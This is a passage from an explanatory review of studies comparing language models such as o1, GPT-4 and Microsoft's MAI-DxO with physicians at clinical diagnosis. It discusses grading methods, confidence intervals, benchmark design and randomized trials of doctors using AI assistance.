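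In the fifth, Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's estimates of how likely a disease was before and after a test with those of 553 practitioners. Their preprint reports mixed results. After a positive stress test for heart disease, the reference probability was 2% to 11%. The model's median estimate was 10.9% and the clinicians' was 70%. After a positive test for urinary infection, the reference was at most 8.3%, but the clinicians estimated 80% and the model 90%.

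### Seventy-six emergency patients

The sixth experiment is the most informative because it used real records and the physicians worked on the same patients as the model. The patients were randomly selected from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and all were later admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The team took the text on file at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after an emergency doctor had seen the patient, and on admission. For each point, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians wrote a differential of up to five diagnoses. Two other attending physicians then scored every list without knowing its source. A Bond score of 4 or 5, for an exact or very close diagnosis, counted as a success.

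| Point in care | o1 | First physician | Second physician | o1's lead, in patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 of 76) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) | 9 and 13 |
| After the emergency doctor | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) | 8 and 15 |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) | 2 and 9 |

At admission, o1's lead over the first physician was two patients out of 76, which could easily be due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only at the first two points in care. The figures are also imprecise because there were so few patients, and the 67.1% at triage has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Even with the full admission notes, o1's five suggestions did not include the diagnosis for 14 patients.

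Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* gives one example of how a model's suggestion might help. A patient with a blood clot in the lungs improved at first and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the medication was failing. The model picked out the patient's history of lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, which turned out to be the explanation.

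"AI outperforms ER doctors" is an inaccurate summary. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, by youcanknowthings, points out that the two physicians were specialists in internal medicine, so no emergency doctor took part. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objects to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in a press release. The model and the physicians wrote second opinions from a file and did not have to make any decisions.

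### A panel of simulated doctors

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to gather its own information. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 of the journal's conferences into simulated encounters. The program or physician being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests, or commit to a single diagnosis.

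A language model called the Gatekeeper stands in for the patient and the laboratory. It has the whole case file, including the answer, and releases a finding only when a contestant specifically asks for it. If a contestant orders a test that the published case does not mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In pilot runs it had replied "Not Available" instead, which let contestants infer that they were on the wrong track. Because the Gatekeeper could still reveal the answer, physicians reviewed 508 of its responses. They flagged eight as possibly inappropriate and agreed that none had leaked the diagnosis.

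Another model, the Judge, scores the contestant's diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because at that level the patient's treatment would be largely the same. The benchmark also adds up costs, charging $300 for each visit to the doctor and taking test prices from an American health system's 2023 list.

MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays the roles of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely conditions and revises it after every finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish those conditions, and Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading one. Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests that would give the same information. Dr. Checklist makes sure the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After a debate, the panel asks a question,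 orders tests or gives its diagnosis.

*顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, retells a case from the journal version. The patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered a string of tests and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. With the five roles, the system connected the gum problems to a past gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, suspected scurvy and ordered a vitamin C level, which confirmed it.

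Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that in the journal version, published on 22 October 2026, MAI-DxO was right in 83% of the complex cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. Most of that lead comes from the underlying model. 字母榜 reports that GPT-5 scored 78.9% without MAI-DxO's panel and 83.2% with it.

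The panel had a larger effect on cost, cutting GPT-5's average from $8,409 per case to $5,430, but the physicians with references spent less, $4,725. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) repeats Microsoft's statement that the system costs half as much as physicians, or even a third. That does not describe the version whose 83.2% accuracy made the headlines. A second version, which is given the price of each test and can cancel the order, spent $2,241 per case and was right in 80.9% of cases. Microsoft can fairly claim that this second version was more accurate than physicians at half the price in simulation.

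Microsoft also tested the system on 325 emergency patients from the MIMIC-IV records. The system was right in about 80% of cases and physicians in about 47%. These patients had common complaints, so the result partly addresses the 2025 preprint's concern that success on rare puzzles might not carry over to everyday illness. However, these records and Brodeur's 76 patients both come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so all the emergency evidence in the two studies is from one Boston hospital.

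### Long lists earn credit

In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter that *Science* also published online, the blogger allenlimd objects to Brodeur's study on the grounds that a list of ten diagnoses has ten chances of being right. On 101 conference cases that physicians had attempted in an earlier study, o1-preview ranked the correct diagnosis first in 67 (66.3%) and listed it among its top ten in 82 (81.2%), so in 15 cases the correct diagnosis was somewhere between second and tenth place.

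The scoring method can affect results more than the choice of model. Across all 143 conferences, o1-preview scores 52% if only its first diagnosis counts, 78.3% if the correct diagnosis can appear anywhere on its list, and 97.9% if suggestions that are close or merely helpful also count. The Bond scale also does not penalize irrelevant suggestions, which the 1994 study of four commercial programs counted.

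Still, a correct diagnosis in fourth place may widen a doctor's thinking, as a second opinion is supposed to do. Physicians' lists get the same credit as the model's, and o1-preview had higher top-1 and top-10 accuracy than the physicians on those 101 conferences.

In the emergency experiment, each list was limited to five diagnoses. The letter describes o1 as putting the correct diagnosis at the top of its list in 67.1% of triage cases, but that figure counts cases where the correct diagnosis was anywhere on the list. Even with a five-diagnosis limit, a physician who lists two has fewer chances to be right than a model that lists five, and doctors who normally have to act on their lists have good reason to keep them short.

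MAI-DxO's result does not have this problem, because the contestant must give a single answer and the Judge marks a correct diagnosis as wrong if an unrelated one comes with it.

### No points off for needless tests

Long answers also score well on management questions. One question in the five management cases asks how to investigate unexplained weight loss. According to allenlimd, its marking scheme offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts no points for excessive or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food.

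The conference experiment has a similar weakness. In one case, a CT scan of the bowel led to a diagnosis of Crohn's disease. The model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, though the preprint shows that it suggested the biopsy only if other findings pointed to leukaemia. The graders gave this plan 1 out of 2, for "helpful", a score that hardly reflects the weeks of appointments the plan would mean for a patient.

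The length of the answers probably does not explain the whole gap in the management cases, because GPT-4 also tends to write long answers and scored only 42% under the same marking scheme.

Nori's benchmark, described in a 2025 preprint, tracks spending on each case. OpenAI's o3 working alone spent $7,850 per case, while the physicians spent $2,963. Models that face no penalty for testing seem to order too many tests. The budgeted panel's results show that designers can correct most of this with a small loss of accuracy.

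Monetary cost is a rough measure of harm, and Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures leave out pain, risk and waiting. They also point out that none of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure false alarms.

### Which doctors, and with what tools

Five of Brodeur's six experiments compare the model with physicians from earlier studies. The physicians' score of 34% on the management cases, for example, comes from Ethan Goh's trials. Brodeur and colleagues reused the same five cases for that experiment, so allenlimd overstates the problem in a blog post introducing the letter by saying that the earlier physicians had answered different cases. However, different people marked the model's and the physicians' answers, and one group may have been more generous. This is unlikely to explain all of the 55-point gap, but it could easily explain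 part of it, and five cases are too few to show how much.

The emergency experiment avoids this because the same graders scored everyone. Its physicians were internists, which was partly fair because every patient ended up on a medical ward or in intensive care, where internists work. At triage, however, they were doing the work of emergency staff. Like the model, they had only text. Brodeur and colleagues note that doctors routinely use what they see and hear, such as how distressed a patient is. A text-only comparison therefore puts physicians at a disadvantage that the model doesn't share.

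The two versions of the MAI-DxO study show how much the physicians' working conditions can matter:

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without reference materials | 19.9% | about 22% |
| Physicians with reference materials | not tested | about 36%, $4,725 per case |
| Model alone | o3: 78.6%, $7,850 | GPT-5: 78.9%, $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9%, $4,735 | 83.2%, $5,430 |
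| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9%, $2,396 | 80.9%, $2,241 |

For the preprint, Nori and colleagues recruited 21 physicians with a median of 12 years' experience and barred them from using search engines, language models and other online sources. The ban was sensible because the conferences are online and a search could have turned up the answer, but few doctors would tackle a baffling case without looking anything up. In the journal version, access to references raised the physicians' score by about 14 points, over three times the 4.3 points that the five roles added to GPT-5.

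The preprint's comparison also used different sets of cases. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent, while the main figures for the programs cover all 304. This mismatch did not favor the programs, which did slightly better on those 56 than on the full set.

The physicians were also generalists working alone. A generalist who suspects a rare cancer refers the patient to a specialist, and the conferences record the work of whole hospital teams. Nori and colleagues ask whether the system should be compared with a single physician or with such a team, but they tested only single physicians. The comparison is still relevant to places where the only doctor available is a generalist, which they mention as a promising use, but it does not show that the system outperforms a hospital team.

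### When graders disagree

Somebody has to decide whether "pulmonary vasculitis" is close enough to the reference diagnosis, and people differ. Raw agreement can hide how much. Suppose that two graders each give full marks to nine answers in ten, at random. They will agree 82% of the time by luck alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

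kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between graders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Brodeur's graders agreed on 87% of the model's test plans, but their kappa was only 0.26 because nearly all the plans got full marks, which made agreement by chance likely. The figure of 87.5% correct plans is therefore less reliable than the raw agreement suggests.

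In the emergency experiment, the two graders gave the same score to 496 of 911 lists (54%, kappa 0.51) and resolved their disagreements by discussion. Many of these may have been over a single point, but the point between 3 and 4 decided whether a list counted as a success. A difference of two patients is therefore too small to be meaningful.

The triage result is harder to dismiss. If graders do not know whose list they are marking, their disagreements are mostly noise, which tends to shrink a real difference rather than create one. To hide the source, the team had another language model spell out abbreviations and put all the lists in the same format. One grader answered "can't tell" about the source for 83.6% of lists and the other for 94.4%.

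The first grader's accuracy in telling model from human was 15.2%. If that is a share of all the lists, more than 90% of this grader's guesses were right, so a minority of lists had a recognisable style. Both graders also belonged to the research team. Some bias at triage is therefore possible, though probably not enough to produce a lead of nine to thirteen patients.

Nori and colleagues used a language model, the Judge, to grade the diagnoses. To check its grading, Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, half from MAI-DxO and half from the physicians it was compared with. They disagreed with the Judge on five, and thought it had been too strict on four of those. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for the program's answers and 0.87 for the physicians'. The regrading found no sign that the Judge favoured MAI-DxO, which was a possible bias because the Judge and the best version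 of MAI-DxO were both built on o3 at the time.

### The reference diagnosis is a judgement

Unlike the conference cases, emergency cases often end without a confirmed diagnosis, so someone has to choose one afterwards. For the patients in Brodeur's study, two physicians separately read the whole record, including later visits, and each chose a final diagnosis before they reconciled their answers. According to the preprint, the same two physicians also graded the lists of diagnoses.

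This could distort the scores in two ways. If a breathless patient has both heart failure and pneumonia, the physicians must decide which one counts, and a list that puts the other first may lose marks. If they misread a case, they will also mark a correct list as wrong, with no third person to notice. A model that tends to interpret records as these two physicians do would score higher without being more accurate.

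To limit errors in the reference diagnoses, the two physicians who set them worked independently at first and could use information from follow-up visits that no program or clinician being tested had. Any remaining errors would lower all the scores, including the clinicians', and would not change the ranking unless they happened to match the way one program or clinician tended to diagnose.

An error in the reference matters more when the program and the clinicians both disagree with it. In the test of probability estimates, an expert panel derived the reference values from published research. For urinary infection, the model and the clinicians both gave estimates far above the reference value, and a reader can conclude that they were all wrong only by trusting the panel.

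### Notes that already contain the doctors' thinking

Clinical text contains doctors' opinions as well as their findings. Brodeur and colleagues report in the preprint that the triage data included a field for a "presumptive diagnosis". The emergency doctor's notes had a section on medical decision making, and the admission notes had an assessment and plan, where doctors write what they believe is wrong. By admission, a program or clinician could therefore do well by copying another doctor's diagnosis from the file.

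A doctor had already worked on the cases, which inflates everyone's score and makes 81.6% a poor estimate of how often o1 would be right without that work. It gives the model no special advantage, because the physicians read the same text.

The gap between o1 and the two physicians shrank from triage to admission. The first physician diagnosed 18 more patients correctly at admission than at triage, the second 15 more, and o1 11 more. This may mean, as allenlimd concludes, that the model's advantage shrinks as information accumulates. But the notes gained both test results and other doctors' opinions over that period, and if everyone reads the same colleague's conclusion, their scores will converge whatever their own ability. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to rerun the experiment with those opinions removed and the findings kept.

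Either way, this problem affects the triage result least, and triage is also where o1's lead over the first physician was widest. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, told Michigan Public that the model works with "messy real-world data" but would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

### What remains of the claim

At triage, with little information and only text, o1 wrote better short lists of diagnoses than two internists did. The model and the internists read the same text, could list at most five diagnoses, and were graded blind. This rules out most alternative explanations, though the result comes from 76 patients at one hospital. MAI-DxO was far more accurate than generalists working alone, both on hard published cases and on a larger set of emergency records. When generalists could use references, the gap on the published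 cases narrowed by about 14 points, to 47. Consulting specialist colleagues might narrow it further, but nobody has measured that. Some of the published cases may also have been in the models' training data, a concern that does not apply to the emergency patients.

The size of these leads depends on the model, and models have improved since o1. A better model would not fix the weaknesses in the scoring, since it could score 95% on the same marking schemes and still order too many tests.

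Neither study compares the program with the doctors who were treating the patients. The physicians in Brodeur's study were outsiders reading a file, and the study reports no score for the treating doctors' working diagnoses. The results therefore can't show how often a program is right when the treating doctors are wrong.

Even for the two outside physicians, the totals don't show how many wrong diagnoses o1 could have corrected or how many right ones it could have spoiled. At triage, o1 was right for 51 patients and the first physician was right for 42. If o1 was right for all of those 42, it could have corrected nine of the physician's diagnoses and spoiled none. If their successes overlapped as little as the totals allow, o1 was right for 34 patients whom the physician got wrong, and wrong for 25 whom the physician got right. In the second case, the tool could help a doctor much more,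 but trusting it too readily would also do much more harm.

On the 70 conferences used to test both models, o1-preview did better than GPT-4 on 17 cases and worse on five, so a stronger model can still fail on cases that a weaker one gets right. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield criticizes the emergency results for lacking an analysis of which patients the model gets wrong. Xing says its errors might be concentrated among the elderly, people who don't speak English, or those with unusual symptoms.

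## Experiments in which clinicians use the program on written cases

To test whether a program improves clinicians' diagnoses, researchers give clinicians written cases and compare the diagnoses they make with and without the program.

Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, recruited 216 participants at three American universities, split equally among faculty internists, senior residents and fourth-year medical students. Each participant worked through nine of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. For each one, they listed possible diagnoses unaided, then consulted either ILIAD or QMR, two of the programs in the 1994 comparison, and made a new list. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 39.5% of cases before the consultation and 45.4% after it.

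Participants added the correct diagnosis after using the program in 232 cases and dropped it in 117, about half as many, which produced that net gain of 115. In the other 82% of cases, using the program did not change whether the correct diagnosis was on the participant's list. Students gained more than doctors did, and QMR's users gained about twice as much as ILIAD's.

### A second look without the program

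Friedman's participants always wrote their first list of diagnoses without the program. Before writing the second, they reread the case, thought about it for longer, and went through the findings one by one to enter them into the program. Any of these steps could have reminded them of a disease they had left off the first list.

No participant took a second look without the program, so its effect can't be separated from the effect of rereading the case. If rereading alone had raised the share of correct lists from 39.5% to 43.5%, the program would account for only about two of the six points gained. Rereading might also have made people worse, by leading them to abandon a good first idea, in which case the program helped by more than six points. A proper control group would reconsider the same cases for the same length of time, with ordinary books and websites, and the researchers would compare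 the two groups' second answers.

Many later experiments had the same weakness. *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system* tested ISABEL on simulated children's cases with 76 doctors and students. In 12.5% of case episodes, they added an important diagnosis after consulting the program. In *Evidence-based decision support for pediatric rheumatology reduces diagnostic errors*, 26 clinicians left the correct diagnosis and its whole category off their lists in 28% of attempts before using the software and 15% after. These clinicians could already use textbooks and web searches on their first attempt, so access to references does not explain the improvement, but the extra look at each case might.

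### What the 1990s programs changed

*Effects of a Decision-Support System on the Diagnostic-Accuracy of Users* (Elstein, 1996) reported a pilot in which 16 doctors and students used ILIAD on nine cases each. In more than 70% of cases, ILIAD's output did not move the correct diagnosis up or down the user's list. ILIAD's own list contained the correct diagnosis in only 38% of cases, so in the rest it could not have pointed users to it, which helps explain why it often made no difference.

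Physicians seem to have done better when the program gave them useful suggestions. *Effects of a decision support system on physicians' diagnostic performance* (Berner, Maisiak and Cobbs, 1999) describes an experiment in which 108 physicians used QMR on cases chosen because the program was known to do well or badly on them. The physicians were more accurate on the cases that suited QMR, and they were more likely to choose the correct diagnosis when QMR displayed it, even among irrelevant suggestions. This eases the concern from the 1994 study that doctors could not find the good suggestions in a long list. The experiment doesn't show how much QMR helped, because none of the physicians worked without it.

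In a companion paper on the same physicians, Berner and Maisiak found that neither the physicians' ratings of QMR's usefulness nor their confidence in their diagnoses consistently matched how well they had done. A hospital could learn from a staff survey whether clinicians liked such a program, but the survey would be a poor substitute for measuring how well they diagnosed with it.

### Suggestions before the doctor has a theory

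In all of these experiments, doctors gathered or read the findings before consulting the program. Olga Kostopoulou, who studies medical decision-making, suspected that they were consulting it too late. Doctors form a few hypotheses within seconds of hearing a complaint, and these guide their questions and how they interpret the answers. By the time they consult the program, they may have missed findings that it needs and settled on a diagnosis.

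*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested this idea with 297 general practitioners (GPs) in England. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. For each case, the GP read a short introduction and then asked for further information, which a researcher gave item by item over the telephone. Every case had one correct diagnosis and a more common alternative that explained some of the symptoms, such as irritable bowel syndrome in a patient with ovarian cancer.

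The researchers randomly assigned the GPs to one of three groups. One group worked unaided. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before asking any questions, and the list stayed on the screen for at least 20 seconds. The third group asked their questions and gave a diagnosis before seeing the diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

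The unaided GPs were right in 63% of cases, those with the late list in 65%, and those with the early list in 69%. The early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.31 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). The factor for the late list was 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37), which could be due to chance. The early list's six-point improvement means one more correct diagnosis for every 17 patients like these, although the data are compatible with anything from one in nine to one in 146.

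*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment with 150 doctors in Greece and found a somewhat larger benefit from the early list (odds ratio 1.67). The two trials together give an odds ratio of 1.40 (1.13 to 1.67). In both countries, doctors who saw the list late rarely changed their minds.

The trials support giving suggestions early over giving none. The evidence for early over late suggestions is weaker, because the reported odds ratios compare each list with no list, and in the English trial the confidence intervals for the two groups' accuracy overlap. The lists were also better than a real program's would be, because they always included the correct diagnosis. The researchers generated them with DXplain, another of the programs from 1994, and had two GPs check them. In the Calgary cases, QMR included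 the correct diagnosis anywhere on its list only 65% of the time. If a list without the correct diagnosis neither helps nor harms, the six-point gain would shrink to about four points with a program that included it that often.

*Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues, 2017) reports the next test, which came closer to a real clinic. In ten-minute appointments, 34 GPs saw actors playing patients while using their usual record software. On a later day, they saw six other actors while using a prototype that displayed suggestions as soon as they entered the reason for the visit. Their accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58%, and they did not order more tests, take longer or leave the patients less satisfied.

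But the session with the prototype always came second, so practice could explain the rise. Kostopoulou and colleagues tested for practice effects by checking whether GPs improved from the first patient to the sixth within a session. They found no significant trend and concluded that the prototype alone was responsible. The check is too weak to support that conclusion. In the first session, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by an estimated 10% with each patient (95% confidence interval −6% to 28%). Over the five steps from first patient to sixth, 10% would compound to 61%, more than the 41% that the team credited to the prototype. The two randomised trials are better evidence that early suggestions work.

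### GPT-4 as an optional extra

Language models let doctors get explanations, arguments and answers to follow-up questions from a program. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) ran the trial that later ones have tried to explain or improve on. In December 2023 they randomly assigned 50 American physicians to use either their usual resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, or those resources plus GPT-4 through the ChatGPT website. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six of the unpublished vignettes from 1994.

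For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, gave the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which physicians had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the group with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. The researchers also entered each case into GPT-4 three times, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

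The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 8 points but could easily have missed a smaller benefit, so it does not show that GPT-4 failed to help doctors, although people often read it that way. Physicians with GPT-4 were also somewhat more likely to get the final diagnosis at least partly right (odds ratio 1.9, 95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.0).

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), a second trial from the same group, found that GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on management, the choice of what to do next for a patient. The trial tested 92 physicians on five cases that unfolded in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 had a mean score of 43.0%, compared with 35.7% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). The benefit was larger on the questions about diagnosis, at 12.1 points.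 Brodeur and colleagues compared o1-preview with the medians from this trial.

Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and wrote longer answers. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the benefit fell to 3.7 points, which was still unlikely to be due to chance. They say GPT-4 may have helped partly by making physicians slow down, and they suggest that future trials include a group asked only to pause and reconsider. Friedman's experiment, a quarter of a century earlier, also lacked such a group.

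### Who goes first

In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in 2025, McDuff and colleagues at Google had 20 clinicians work on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conferences. Everyone made a first list of diagnoses unaided. For the second list, a control group could use search engines and standard references, and the other clinicians could also use a Google language model tuned for differential diagnosis. The correct diagnosis was among the first ten in 36.1% of unassisted lists, 44.4% of lists made with search, and 51.7% of lists made with the model. Without the control group, the whole gain of more than 15 points would have seemed to come from the model, but about half of it came from looking again with ordinary tools. The remaining 7 points are a fair estimate of what the model added, though the cases were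 famously hard and the model's developers ran the test.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, reused Goh's six cases and marking scheme with a version of GPT-4 that followed detailed instructions for working with a doctor. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 physicians pasted the full text of each case into the model. Of these, 27 read its diagnoses and next steps before answering. The other 43 answered first and pasted in their answers. The model then produced its own assessment, a table showing where its answers and the physician's agreed and differed, and a critique of each diagnosis.

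Physicians scored 85% when the model answered first and 82% when it answered second, compared with 75% for physicians without the model. The difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians scored 8.9 points higher when the model answered first (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), which fits Kostopoulou's argument for early suggestions. However, when the model answers first, the doctor's own first thoughts go unrecorded.

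The 75% comes from the first answers of the 43 physicians who consulted the model second. Their rise from 75% to 82% is another before-and-after result, since none of them took a second look without the model. Comparing the 75% with the 85% is sounder because the two figures come from different physicians, assigned at random. Physicians who knew they would get a second attempt may still have put less effort into the first, but probably not much less, because their 75% is close to the 74% in Goh's control group, which had only one attempt.

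When the model answered after the physician, its answer was less independent than a second opinion should be. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to disregard the physician's answers, but in a sample of cases its list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, compared with 3% when it was not. A doctor may mistake such a list for independent confirmation. One remedy is for the software to withhold the doctor's answer until the model has produced its own.

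### Faster, surer and no more accurate

A trial of Prof. Valmed, a commercial language model with retrieval, found no gain in accuracy. Since March 2025, the product has held the European mark that allows its sale for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes the trial, in which Johannes Knitza of the University of Marburg and colleagues gave three published rheumatology cases to 82 physicians in Germany and Norway, only about a quarter of whom were rheumatologists. The control group could use any resource except language models, according to Veeva's *evaluation of a retrieval augmented large language model as a diagnostic copilot*, a registry entry for the trial.

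The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 33.3% of cases with Prof. Valmed and 35.0% without it, a difference of about two answers. When any of three diagnoses could count as correct, the rates were 49.2% with the tool and 39.2% without it, but with so few cases this difference was not statistically significant. Physicians who used the tool took an average of 94 seconds per case, and those who did not took 206.

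The physicians given Prof. Valmed first answered without it, and only 22% of those answers were correct. After they used it, 33% were correct. Without a control group, this increase would have looked like a substantial benefit, but physicians who used ordinary references did just as well.

Users' confidence rose more than their accuracy. They rated their confidence at 39% on average before consulting the tool and 57% afterwards, when a third of their answers were correct. More than 80% said they would use it again. Nearly all of Everett's physicians also liked their tool, and theirs had raised their scores, so enthusiasm for a tool still doesn't indicate its effect on accuracy, just as it didn't with QMR. Saving time is a benefit if doctors use that time well, but less of one if they would otherwise have used it to notice that the answer was wrong.

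### How large is the average benefit?

To combine experiments that use different scales, researchers convert each result to a standard unit. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

g = (average with the tool − average without it) / standard deviation

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found a g of 0.20 in favour of assistance from language models. Here g is the standardised difference between group means, with a small correction for studies with few participants. The team's update, reported in Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), covers 42 studies up to June 2026 and gives a g of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27).

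If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.22 means that the average assisted physician would score higher than about 59% of unassisted physicians, compared with 50% for the average unassisted physician. A randomly chosen assisted physician would score higher than a randomly chosen unassisted one about 56% of the time.

Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 16.2 points when planning their 2024 trial, so the pooled estimate of g = 0.22 corresponds to about 3.6 points. Their trial could reliably detect only a benefit of at least 8 points, so its null result is consistent with the pooled estimate. GPT-4 may have helped those physicians by about that much, but the trial was too small to detect it.

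The narrow interval applies to the average across studies and is of little use for predicting how much any particular tool helps. Benefits varied widely between specialties and models, and most of the trials were preprints or took place in simulated settings. Adding 27 studies and a year of newer research barely changed the estimate. If doctors automatically performed better when assisted by better models, the estimate might have risen more, although the pooled data still include the old studies, and many recent studies tested old models.

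Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, used stricter criteria and found much less to pool. They searched up to June 2025 and accepted ten peer-reviewed studies, only two of which measured accuracy in a comparable way. The pooled result of those two suggests that assisted clinicians were right 1.59 times as often as unassisted ones, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether assistance helped or harmed accuracy. In two studies that scored diagnosis and management together, the benefit was 4.9 points (0.7 to 9.1), but Wang and colleagues calculated that the next such study could plausibly find anything from 32 points worse to 41 points better. They found that assistance saved no time overall.

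The two reviews' estimates are closer than their intervals suggest, since 4.9 points is about what Tretow's estimate would predict on a scale like Goh's. The average benefit is probably real but small, and neither review shows whether the particular tool a hospital is about to buy will provide it.

### Why assisted doctors can score below the model

Goh's 2024 trial is best known for the 16 points between physicians with GPT-4 and GPT-4 by itself. Later trials found smaller gaps or none:

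| Trial | Tool | Without tool | With tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| GPT-4 assistance, management | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Google's tuned model | 44.4% (with search) | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 85% | 87% to 90% |
| Everett and colleagues, model second | Customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% | 87% to 90% |
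| MedPage Today, on Knitza's trial | Prof. Valmed | 35.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row are safe. (Everett and colleagues give several figures for the model alone, depending on the analysis.)

Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians did not know how to prompt GPT-4, whereas the researchers had refined their own prompt. Everett's result supports this, because most of the gap between physicians and the model disappeared once physicians pasted in whole cases and the software supplied the instructions. The cases were the same and the model's own score was no higher. But the physicians also differed, since about 9% of Everett's had never used a language model, compared with a fifth of those with GPT-4 in Goh's trial. The management trial is harder to reconcile with the prompting explanation, because its physicians used ordinary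 GPT-4 with only basic training and still matched the model.

Another possible explanation is distrust, where the doctor reads the correct answer but keeps the wrong one. Kostopoulou's late group did roughly this with their lists. Distrust fits the newer tools less well. In Everett's trial, 14 of the physicians who answered first wrote nothing to the model beyond the required input, yet all 14 changed something after reading its opinion. In exploratory analyses of the Prof. Valmed trial, physicians often relied on the tool too much and seldom too little. Goh and colleagues saved nearly all of their transcripts, which could be used to separate distrust from poor prompting. If GPT-4 named the correct diagnosis during the conversation and the physician left it out, poor prompting does not explain the error.

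The time limit may also have lowered the physicians' scores. Goh's physicians had an hour for six cases, including the time they spent reading GPT-4's replies, and completed a median of five. The model had no such limit. In the management trial, though, each extra minute on a case was associated with only 0.6 more points, so even several more minutes would close little of a 16-point gap.

Scoring probably accounts for more of the gap. Goh's marking scheme gives 12 of its 19 marks for evidence for and against the three diagnoses, and only two for the final diagnosis. A missing answer earns no marks. A physician who is sure of the diagnosis may see little reason to write out the evidence for and against two alternatives, while a language model will fill in every box. The gap of 16 percentage points is about three marks per case, and incomplete answers could produce it even if every diagnosis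 were correct. The management trial offers some support for this explanation, since longer answers scored higher there and adjusting for length removed almost half of GPT-4's benefit.

There is also an arithmetical reason to expect doctors using a very good model to score lower than the model alone. A doctor who reviews the model's answers lowers the score by rejecting right ones and raises it by correcting wrong ones. If the model is right in nine cases out of ten, a doctor who rejects 5% of the right answers has to correct 45% of the wrong ones to match the model's score. If the model is right in only one case out of three, the same doctor has to correct only 2.5% of the wrong ones. The doctor's judgement is no worse with the better model, but there are more right answers to reject and fewer wrong ones to correct.

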